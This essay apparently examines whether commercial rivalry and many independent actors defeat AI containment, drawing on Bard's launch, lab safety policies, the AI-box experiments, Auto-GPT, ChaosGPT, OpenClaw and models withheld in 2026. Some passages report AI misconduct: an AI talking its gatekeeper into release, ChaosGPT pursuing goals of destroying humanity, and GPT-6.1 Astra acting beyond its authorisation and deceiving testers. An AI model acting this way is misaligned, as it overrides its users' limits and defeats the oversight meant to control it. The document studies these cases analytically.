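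In March, Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready, and people familiar with the matter said she overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision hadn't been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

Some Google employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes" in the code red. Before then, Google's engineers sometimes had trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models. Rivalry may therefore have reduced bureaucracy as well as caution.

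In a 2025 interview, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, also quotes him as saying that the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out. Whether this amounts to an admission that OpenAI forced Google to hurry depends on the date he was counting from. A few months after ChatGPT's release was March 2023, when Google launched Bard anyway. If he meant a few months after Bard's launch, competition made a large difference to the date. The changes to Google's reviews are better evidence, because they closely followed ChatGPT's release and people described them within months.

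Google lowered its standards for releasing a product because a competitor had acted. Its reviewers objected mainly to Bard's inaccurate and dangerous answers, such as advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. They weren't trying to keep Bard from accessing people's email. The case shows that rivalry can overcome a large company's caution about releasing a product. It seems reasonable to expect that rivalry would also overcome caution about giving a product access to email or payments, but this case doesn't show that.

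Being first also brought less benefit than Schillace's email suggested. Naishadham (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*, reported that Nadella admitted in court, eight months after the launch, that even ChatGPT hadn't helped Bing's market share. Rivalry can still force a company to act when the benefit proves small, because executives respond to the losses they expect.

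### Agents that arrived close together

Several developers released agents in quick succession. OpenAI launched Operator 93 days after Anthropic launched computer use. Google and Microsoft had agents in preview at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse.

These dates are compatible with rivalry, but they would look much the same if models everywhere had become good enough for this work at about the same time. Three weeks is also too short to build a product like Dots in response to a competitor, although it might be long enough to bring a launch forward. Showing that rivalry forced a launch would take evidence like that about Google, such as a shortened review or an executive who had wanted more time, and the companies' own accounts of these launches contain none. Meta did launch Muse despite internal concerns about sensitive data, but Dots wasn't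 on sale yet, so its release can't have prompted the launch.

In one case, rivalry apparently delayed agents. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own after Google released Gemini 3. He told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects. LLMrefs' *OpenAI declares "code red" as Google catches up in AI race* lists shopping agents, health agents and a personal assistant called Pulse among them. LLMrefs is a vendor's blog, but Goldman also reported that OpenAI postponed other initiatives, including advertising. Competition pushed OpenAI to work on what it thought customers would compare next, which that month was the quality of its chatbot.

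A rival's launch didn't always make other developers hurry. In August 2025, a month after OpenAI began selling ChatGPT agent, Anthropic offered its browser extension to only 1,000 subscribers.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Some developers state in advance, in their safety policies, how they mean to react to a competitor. This makes the policies unusually good evidence of motive, though they are also easy to misquote.

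OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards that OpenAI requires before it releases a model that could help to cause severe harm. It counts harm as severe if it would kill or badly hurt thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A section headed "Marginal risk" considers what happens if another leading developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust the level of its own safeguards in that area, but only if:

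- it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line that introduces this policy in OpenAI's announcement. Read alone, the line sounds like permission to copy the least careful company. The policy's actual conditions are stricter, but they still leave OpenAI a lot of room. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100 and a rival released a dangerous system at 40, OpenAI could drop from 90 to 41, provided OpenAI itself judged that the overall risk wouldn't rise much. Only a developer without such a rule could start a race to weaken safeguards, however, because any developer that adopted the rule would have to stay stricter than the one it was reacting to.

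The clause could apply to containment, because OpenAI's examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include withholding the output channels and permissions it would need to do harm, and having people and other AI systems oversee its actions. OpenAI could therefore loosen these restrictions in response to a rival without breaking its own policy.

However, OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that another company's unprotected system would raise the baseline risk and so limit how much good OpenAI's own safeguards could do. This reasoning isn't about losing customers, and a company with no interest in profit could share it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause, so the clause shows only what the company was prepared to do.

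Anthropic went further by changing the policy itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

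Anthropic's explanation resembles the game in which a player does best by copying its rival. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. But it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up a restriction because of what it expected competitors to do, before any of them had forced it to.

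In its public statements, Anthropic put more weight on competition. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the competitive-pressure explanation was oversimplified but not wrong. He also reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. A company that wants to drop a promise has a reason to blame its rivals, so Anthropic's statements can't show how much pressure it was under.

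Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and no report of the change describes it as giving a model new access to the web or to anyone's accounts. The policy keeps some protections regardless of what competitors do, including classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. The revision is therefore strong evidence that a safety-minded developer will weaken a commitment partly because of rivalry, but much weaker evidence that rivalry leads developers to loosen containment.

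The new policy also contains promises that work in the opposite direction. Anthropic commits to following its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, whereas OpenAI's clause describes how it might respond when a rival is less careful. If developers are in the middle range of the game, where each prefers to copy the other, a believable promise like Anthropic's could help keep both safe. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix on such commitments.

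### How Sotala's claims turned out

Sotala was right that the pressure would appear early. Google changed its reviews in response to ChatGPT, which made frequent mistakes and couldn't take actions outside the conversation. But he had pictured systems that were "comfortably narrow", and ChatGPT could already discuss almost any subject. His trading example doesn't count as a forecast, because Knight Capital's loss happened four years before he wrote.

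His claim about established firms was right about Google but wrong about Microsoft. Google kept LaMDA from the public, and according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Sundar Pichai Confirms Google Was Developing ChatGPT-Style AI*, Pichai later said that it had faced more reputational risk than smaller companies such as OpenAI. Microsoft was also a large company and had reason to be cautious, having once withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users got it to produce racist messages. But it had little to lose in search, where few people used Bing, while Google had a $149 billion business to protect. How much a firm stood to lose in a particular market seems to have mattered more than its size or age. Even Google's caution lasted less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

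The record on who moved first is mixed:

| Step | First to offer it, among the companies discussed here | Kind of company | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that searches the web, 2021 | Facebook (BlenderBot 2) | Established | OpenAI (WebGPT), a few months later |
| General chatbot with a mass audience, November 2022 | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Startup | Google (Bard), March 2023 |
| Search engine with a ChatGPT-style chatbot, by January 2023 | You.com and Perplexity | Startups | Microsoft (Bing Chat), February 2023 |
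| Model that operates a whole computer, October 2024 | Anthropic | Startup | OpenAI (Operator, limited to a browser), January 2025 |
| Always-on personal agent, September 2026 | Meta (Muse) | Established | OpenAI (Dots), three weeks later |

Startups led in three of the five rows, all between 2022 and 2024. That is roughly what Sotala expected, but five cases chosen from well-known products are a small sample. The line between startups and large companies is also blurred, since OpenAI had Microsoft's backing when it launched ChatGPT and was no longer a startup by 2026. Meta's lead with Muse is the clearest case against the prediction, because an agent with access to people's email and shopping is the sort of product a large company had most reason to fear releasing. Counting hobbyists and open-source projects would change the order again.

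The most direct evidence is for release through trust. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. This is what Sotala called confidence in lack of capability. It also weakens the case that rivalry drove the earlier launches, because a developer that believes its model is harmless has little reason to hold it back.

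The same document says that OpenAI could not rely on those limitations for much longer and would need safeguards instead. The 2026 releases depended more on developers' confidence in the protections around a model, a reason that fits neither of Sotala's two categories.

Sotala's starting point, that a business without autonomous AI would lose to one that had it, is the hardest part to judge. When Pan and colleagues studied companies that used agents in 2025, most still tightly limited what their agents could do on their own because the agents made mistakes. If competitors had been winning by giving agents more freedom, these companies would probably have loosened the limits quickly. The models have improved a lot since then, so the pressure Sotala described may only now be affecting the customers he had in mind.

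## The claim that someone will always let it out

The argument from rivalry applies only to developers who watch each other. A blunter prediction, which doesn't depend on rivalry, is that somebody will let a contained AI out whatever most people decide. This can mean either that a clever AI will persuade its gatekeeper to release it, or that many people will each control a copy of the AI or an equally capable system, and at least one of them will choose to connect it.

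### Talking the gatekeeper round

The best-known evidence for the first meaning comes from an argument on a mailing list in 2002. One member, Nathan Russell, saw no danger because he thought he could always refuse to let an AI out. Yudkowsky proposed testing this with a role-play in which he would play a contained AI and Russell its gatekeeper. They would type to each other in private for at least two hours, and if Russell hadn't let the AI out by then, Yudkowsky would pay him $10. Russell later told the list that he had let the AI out.

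David McFadzean, who ran the list, still thought that even a superintelligence could not persuade him to let it out. He played in July for $20, with the same result. Yudkowsky tells the story in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, a podcast transcript that MIRI published in 2018.

The first two games had hardly any rules beyond secrecy and a minimum time. After the second, Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, announced a protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat them. Yudkowsky set these main conditions:

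- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including flat refusal or dropping out of character.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.
- The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats. Within the story, the AI can promise anything, and if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can simply produce one.
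- There is one gatekeeper, who has sole power over the decision and can't consult friends or a committee.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

One list member called this ridiculous and asked what would stop the person playing the AI from lying about following the rules. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, replied that the gatekeeper had the final say on what broke the rules and had to announce the release personally. That is a good reason to believe the wins happened, but it doesn't explain them.

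Yudkowsky kept the winning argument secret because he thought people who read it would say that it wouldn't have worked on them and feel safe again. He wanted them in the position they would be in with a smarter mind, unable to list everything it might try. The secrecy also means that outsiders can't rule out mundane explanations. For example, a gatekeeper might have given in because a win for the AI player would draw attention to the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky says that he offered no real-world inducements in either game, but only the players can check this.

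Yudkowsky later disclosed three more games, played after people had offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. His overall record was three wins in five, which is less impressive than the two famous wins suggest. The stakes have also become confused in retelling. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that he bet nothing against the gatekeeper's $20, but his page from 2002 says he would pay if he lost.

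Other people have repeated the game. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, calls winning "ridiculously easy", but only one of the two wins was as the AI; the other was as the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game from the gatekeeper's side. Such reports can't provide a success rate, because the players are volunteers interested in the subject and a surprising defeat makes a better story than a gatekeeper refusing for two hours. Yudkowsky described his own results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

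The games still cast serious doubt on the idea that firm resolve makes a person immune to persuasion. Yudkowsky, with only human intelligence, got at least two people to let him out who had been sure they wouldn't. The games can't show how well a properly designed box would work, since a laboratory could require several people to agree to a release. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers but left that to others.

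In the nearest real case, a chatbot won over one employee, but there were other gatekeepers and he had no power to release it. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, was sentient, and that he had put it in touch with a lawyer at its request. Google suspended him and later dismissed him.

### Whether the experiments changed any famous minds

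The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson is sometimes cited as a sceptic whom the AI-box results converted, but the conversion is best treated as unconfirmed. In the 2018 podcast, the writer Sam Harris gave him as an example of someone who would shoot the AI or unplug it. Yudkowsky replied that Tyson hadn't imagined himself inside the box, smarter than the person holding the gun. Neither mentioned Tyson changing his mind. If he did change it, he didn't become a pessimist about AI in general. At a later conference, he dismissed the idea of AI overlords dominating the world, according to InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*.

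Just before that exchange in the podcast, Harris said people assume that "we're not going to be so stupid" as to put such a system on the internet. Yudkowsky laughed, and Harris said he wasn't sure the assumption was true, but suggested accepting it for the sake of argument. They then spent several minutes on how an AI might manipulate its guard. Developers later did put AI systems on the internet, the possibility the two had set aside.

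Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, described the same assumption in March 2026 at a debate that Tyson hosted. In the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), he recalls hearing for years that "no one would ever be dumb enough to put this AI on the Internet". The next objection, he said, was that nobody would be dumb enough to train AIs to run autonomously. The transcript credits the first remark to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, but the speaker is making Soares's argument and Schmidt disputes it moments later.

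Persuasion doesn't explain how AI systems got connected to the outside world between 2021 and 2026. No developer seems to have opened a channel because its model argued for one. OpenAI, for example, gave ChatGPT a browser because users wanted one. Yudkowsky's claim, which was about minds far beyond any human's, remains untested because developers connected their systems before any AI had to persuade them to.

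In the 2002 rules, Yudkowsky considered a gatekeeper who lets the AI send any GET request, thinking this is "input-only access". He didn't count that as a win in the game, but he thought a real AI could obviously use it to escape. In 2021 OpenAI gave this kind of access to WebGPT, and later to ChatGPT, and both times described the limit to GET requests as a safety measure.

### Fifty actors with a 2% chance each

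The second meaning is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that n actors each have a contained AI, and that each will release it with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that one of them holds back is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 50 actors each independently have a 2% chance of releasing an AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. To lower that to 10%, each actor would have to be about 99.8% likely to hold back. With 500 actors at 2% each, a release is practically certain.

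The letter n can also stand for the number of occasions. If five developers each face the decision ten times, the result is the same 64%, provided that the decisions are independent.

Actors' decisions are rarely independent, since actors read the same news, obey the same laws and often use the same model. In every row of the table below, each of the 50 actors has a 2% chance of releasing, so the average number of releases is still one.

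| How the 50 decisions are related | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| In half of possible worlds nobody would release; in the other half each has a 4% chance | 44% |
| Five blocs of ten, each acting as one | 10% |
| All 50 act as one | 2% |
| Exactly one acts, because the others hold back | 100% |

When actors tend to make the same decision, it is less likely that any actor will release an AI, but if one does, many others are more likely to do so too. If all 50 always make the same decision, there is a 2% chance that they all release one.

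Commercial pressure could push toward the opposite case, shown in the last row. If 49 companies refuse to sell something that people want, the fiftieth can have the whole market. Their caution increases its reward for releasing, so its probability of release rises as theirs falls. A law that applied to everyone would instead make the 50 companies behave more like one actor.

### Why the least cautious estimate decides

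The formula doesn't require anyone to be greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N people who each want to take some step only if it would do more good than harm. The step's true value is V, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. If the step is harmful, V is negative, and a person takes it by mistake whenever the error is big enough to make the estimate positive. This happens with probability

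p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of the N people makes the mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One person will wrongly judge the value to be positive 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% among four people and 82% among ten. The average of their estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the most optimistic person's estimate determines the outcome.

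One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm", but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can pool their information, or each can ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. Under one set of assumptions, each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. In the example with a true value of −1, this higher threshold would cut the chance of a mistake from 50% to about 9%. It would also block some good steps. If the true value were +1, the chance that somebody acted would fall from nearly 100%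 to 94%.

Critics doubt that the curse does much harm in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. People who ignored a cautious majority have also published things that deserved publishing.

The model fits AI containment imperfectly because it assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Most people who connect an AI to their email want help with their email. They may be right that it will help them, and they don't consider any harm to others. This self-interest can make p much larger than honest error would. The model also assumes the step has the same value whoever takes it, but one programmer running an agent at home matters far less than a company giving it to millions of people.

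### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

On 30 March 2023, a week after OpenAI announced plugins, a game developer called Toran Bruce Richards published a free program called Auto-GPT. It turned OpenAI's models into an agent by running them in the kind of loop Tallinn had described in 2011. The user typed in goals, and the program could then search the web, read and write files, and run Python programs that the model had written. By default it asked for approval before each step, but users could turn this off with a "continuous mode".

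Another programmer, Yohei Nakajima, released a similar agent, BabyAGI, at about the same time. Auto-GPT collected more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in roughly a month. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Many people who tried Auto-GPT found that it got stuck in loops and ran up a bill.

OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT did little to limit what others could do with its models. ChatGPT's own browser was still on a waitlist and couldn't fill in forms, but OpenAI was also selling access to its models through its API, and any customer could write a program that called them in a loop. Richards was using one of the best models in the world 16 days after OpenAI released it.

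In early April an anonymous user set Auto-GPT running in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT. Its goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It looked up the most powerful nuclear weapons, tried to recruit a second AI agent, which declined, and posted threats on Twitter. Twitter later suspended the account, and ChaosGPT did no known damage.

ChaosGPT is the purest example of the many-actors claim, because its user needed no commercial motive and wasn't making an honest mistake about the common good. Almost nobody with access to these models wanted to do this, but it took only one person. If each of 100,000 people independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing something, the chance that at least one will is 99.995%. However, ChaosGPT couldn't carry out the instructions it was given.

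### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI could have cut off ChaosGPT by cancelling the user's access. A developer loses that power when it publishes a model's weights, the files of numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model on their own machine, attach any tool and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Everyone who downloads the model is in effect the sole gatekeeper of their own copy, because the developer can't see what they do or take the files back.

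On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March somebody posted them on the message board 4chan, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Most of the recipients presumably kept to Meta's terms, but a single leak was enough to make the weights public. If 1,000 people had the files and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. That July, Meta openly published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and many other developers have since published theirs.

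Open weights therefore put a hard limit on what developers can contain. A company can train a model to ask before acting, or put it in a sandbox in its own app, but neither measure contains a copy on somebody else's computer. The remaining limits are the difficulty of running a large model and the absence of any dangerous abilities the developer left out.

### OpenClaw

In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the agent now called OpenClaw. It was called Clawdbot until Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Depending on what the user allows, it can read and change files, run commands, control a browser, send email and manage a calendar. It also checks at intervals for anything it needs to do. The user picks the model, either a commercial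 one reached through an API or an open-weight one on the same machine.

Steinberger's project spread suddenly in late January 2026. At the end of the month he counted more than 100,000 GitHub stars, and two million visitors in one week. Reliable user numbers don't exist. The most quoted figure is the roughly 1.5 million agents soon listed on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind those accounts.

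| Case | Date | Model | What it could reach | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak | 3 March 2023 | Meta's, from leaked weights | Anything its user attached | No count |
| Auto-GPT | 30 March 2023 | OpenAI's, through the API | Web searches, files, its own Python programs | Over 100,000 stars in about a month |
| ChaosGPT | April 2023 | OpenAI's, through the API | The same, plus a Twitter account | One user |
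| OpenClaw | November 2025 | The user's choice | Files, commands, browser, email, messaging apps | Over 100,000 stars by the end of January 2026 |

Security researchers soon found hundreds of harmful add-ons in OpenClaw's public library, and a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's agent through a single malicious link. A large company would have had trouble releasing such a product, but Steinberger was able to, and the public had an always-on personal agent about ten months before Meta launched Muse. In February 2026 he joined OpenAI to work on personal agents, and OpenAI launched Dots in September. It isn't clear whether OpenClaw led either company to launch sooner, but it had shown both that people wanted a personal agent enough to accept the risks. One actor's release probably made releases by others more likely, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

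The many-actors claim has held up every time for models that anyone can obtain. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that smaller actors connect new AIs to every tool they can as soon as they can, as they did in these cases. But the forecast was easy to make, and "let it out" gives the people involved too much credit, because except in the LLaMA leak, they used what a developer had already chosen to sell or publish.

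### Models that stay with one developer

If a developer keeps the weights private and offers no API, even a million reckless programmers can't release the model. The number of parties who could release one, n, falls to the handful of companies with a comparable model. If five companies each have a 2% chance of releasing theirs on a single occasion, the chance that at least one does is about 10%.

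Inside one company, involving more people can make a release less likely. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block a step. If a release needs five people to agree and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, it goes ahead only 59% of the time. But this holds only if any one refusal stops the release. Google launched Bard even though its reviewers had concluded that it wasn't ready.

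A thief or a disgruntled employee could still copy the files. The formula applies to that risk too, with n as the number of people who have access. The LLaMA leak is a warning, though only a loose parallel, since Meta had deliberately sent those files outside the company. Fewer people have access to a closely held model, the developer can keep reducing that number, and copying the model would be a crime.

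Yudkowsky and Soares use a different argument to extend the claim to closed models. If one company kept its AI too constrained to act, they write, control of the future would go to an AI from "a more reckless actor". This requires a second developer that is about as capable as the first and less careful. Auto-GPT and OpenClaw are not evidence that one exists, because they show what people do with a model once they have it. A cautious developer's restrictions can matter until somebody else builds or publishes a model as good, since only that developer's decision counts until then.

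## Where developers kept restrictions at a commercial cost

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models that customers would have paid for, and OpenAI also tightened its controls on models it was still developing. When only one company has a model, it can keep the model restricted for as long as it is willing to lose money by doing so, but the strongest form of the prediction implies that no company will be willing for long.

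A developer can delay a model's release, limit who may use it or for what, or isolate it by cutting it off from the internet and other systems, which is what the early writers meant by containment. A delayed or limited model isn't necessarily isolated, because a company can keep it from the public for a year while its own engineers run it with every tool they have. Most of the 2026 cases were delays or limits on access, so they are better evidence about whether commercial pressure always defeats restrictions than about whether anyone will accept the commercial cost of keeping an AI isolated.

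| Case | Kind | Who went without what | How long | Likely cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Delay | All customers, the model | 50 days from cancellation to successor | A modest upgrade, some weeks late | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Limited access | Nearly everyone, the model | About two months | General sales of its best model | Fable 5, a public model with classifiers |
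| Astra's strongest hacking abilities (OpenAI) | Limited access | Most customers, some uses | Since Sept 2026 | Interruptions to legitimate work | Still in force |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Isolation by default | The agent, internet access | Since May 2025 | Extra setup for some tasks | Optional access since June 2025; default unchanged |
| Training runs (OpenAI) | Isolation | Models in training, internet access | In force in Nov 2026 | Slower development | Still in force |

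### A cancelled release and its replacement

OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra before it shelved another model. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. But OpenAI said it would still release Astra eventually, and customers were using GPT-6 Astra within five weeks.

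Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as "laziness", but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, while *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) called it a cancellation and noted that there was no new date.

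OpenAI eventually replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November to paying ChatGPT users and to programmers through the API, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). OpenAI presumably judged that the new version met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade.

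That upgrade was probably modest. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but the testing company Artificial Analysis found the two level on its index of coding ability. GPT-6.1 Astra may have fallen between them. OpenAI also had other models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol before the November launch, so it shelved only the most capable 6.1 model.

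OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because people were using Astra so heavily. A company that is turning customers away doesn't lose much by offering one fewer product. OpenAI would have lost more if GPT-6.1 Astra had been cheaper to run, but no figures seem to be public.

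Even so, the restriction was real and had a commercial cost. OpenAI had expected to sell the model within weeks, and its annual developer conference, an obvious place to announce it, was the next day. Nobody outside the company had forced it to stop. If commercial pressure always prevailed, OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning, much as Google had released Bard as an experiment.

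### What slower development costs

The larger commercial cost may come from slower development. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks during the summer, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation, network controls and monitoring of its training systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

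The total delay is hard to estimate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had not said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI paused for two weeks even though at least one rival, Anthropic, chose not to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. A strict version of the argument that competition defeats containment would not predict OpenAI's decision. But Axios also pointed out that neither company was stopping, and a company could make up two weeks later on.

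*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI says that the pauses had a competitive cost and argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. A company that wants credit for caution, and wants its rivals bound by the same rules, has an interest in making that cost sound large. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any estimate of the revenue or market share it lost.

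### Limited access to Mythos and Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Instead it gave access to about a dozen large companies, mostly in technology, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as capable.

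The restriction on who could use a model of this class lasted about two months. In June Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that restricted what most people could use it for. It kept the Mythos name for models with narrower access. Anthropic thus loosened the restriction on access after adding another protection, and the most dangerous uses remained closed to most customers.

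Giving up general sales of its best model for those two months must have cost Anthropic something, but the amount is hard to estimate, since the chosen organisations included some of the world's largest software buyers and a model that its maker considers too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of free publicity. Anthropic might also have had too few computers to serve such a large model to the whole public in April, which would partly explain the restriction.

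Some limits on access in 2026 came from the US government. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in late June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, approving access customer by customer. Sam Altman reportedly wrote in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model".

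These interventions are evidence against the claim that no restriction can survive commercial pressure, but they aren't evidence either way about developers' willingness to restrain themselves. Gwern had allowed for regulation in his original argument. The interventions also show that a government can overrule a company's commercial interest within days when the model is on the company's own computers, which it couldn't do with downloaded weights.

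OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities have outlasted its delay of the model. At the start of September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop a customer's task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. This also affected long-running agents, where interruptions are most annoying because the customer may have left the agent to work overnight.

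OpenAI tightened these safeguards in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, even as it competed harder on price, charging 20% less for input and output than it had for GPT-6 Astra. According to EconoTimes, the company admitted that the new limits might restrict some legitimate security research. Security researchers are a small part of its market, however, and a restriction that annoyed most programmers might not last as long.

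### What the withheld models could still reach

These restrictions limited the customers or the permitted uses, but as far as the public evidence shows, they did not keep the models isolated. The organisations with Mythos Preview used it to examine their own code, so they gave it access to that code and to testing tools. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, where it could act as an agent.

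GPT-6.1 Astra also had tools during OpenAI's testing. According to Gangwar, it interacted with outside tools and services and went beyond its assigned task without asking for permission. Testers can provide imitation services, so this doesn't prove that the model had free access to the internet. But it was built to do long tasks by itself rather than only exchange text, and one of OpenAI's objections was that it did more than its user had authorised.

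It is unclear whether OpenAI's employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after September. The company treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own alignment tests and monitoring. Jain said that development inside the company should also be safe, but that OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for models it shipped to users. A model could therefore fail the test for public release and still be acceptable for internal use.

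OpenAI restricted internal use of the first Astra model. In August, OpenAI said it was introducing isolated testing environments and limiting network and tool access for its more capable models. It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, which implies that activities meeting them could continue.

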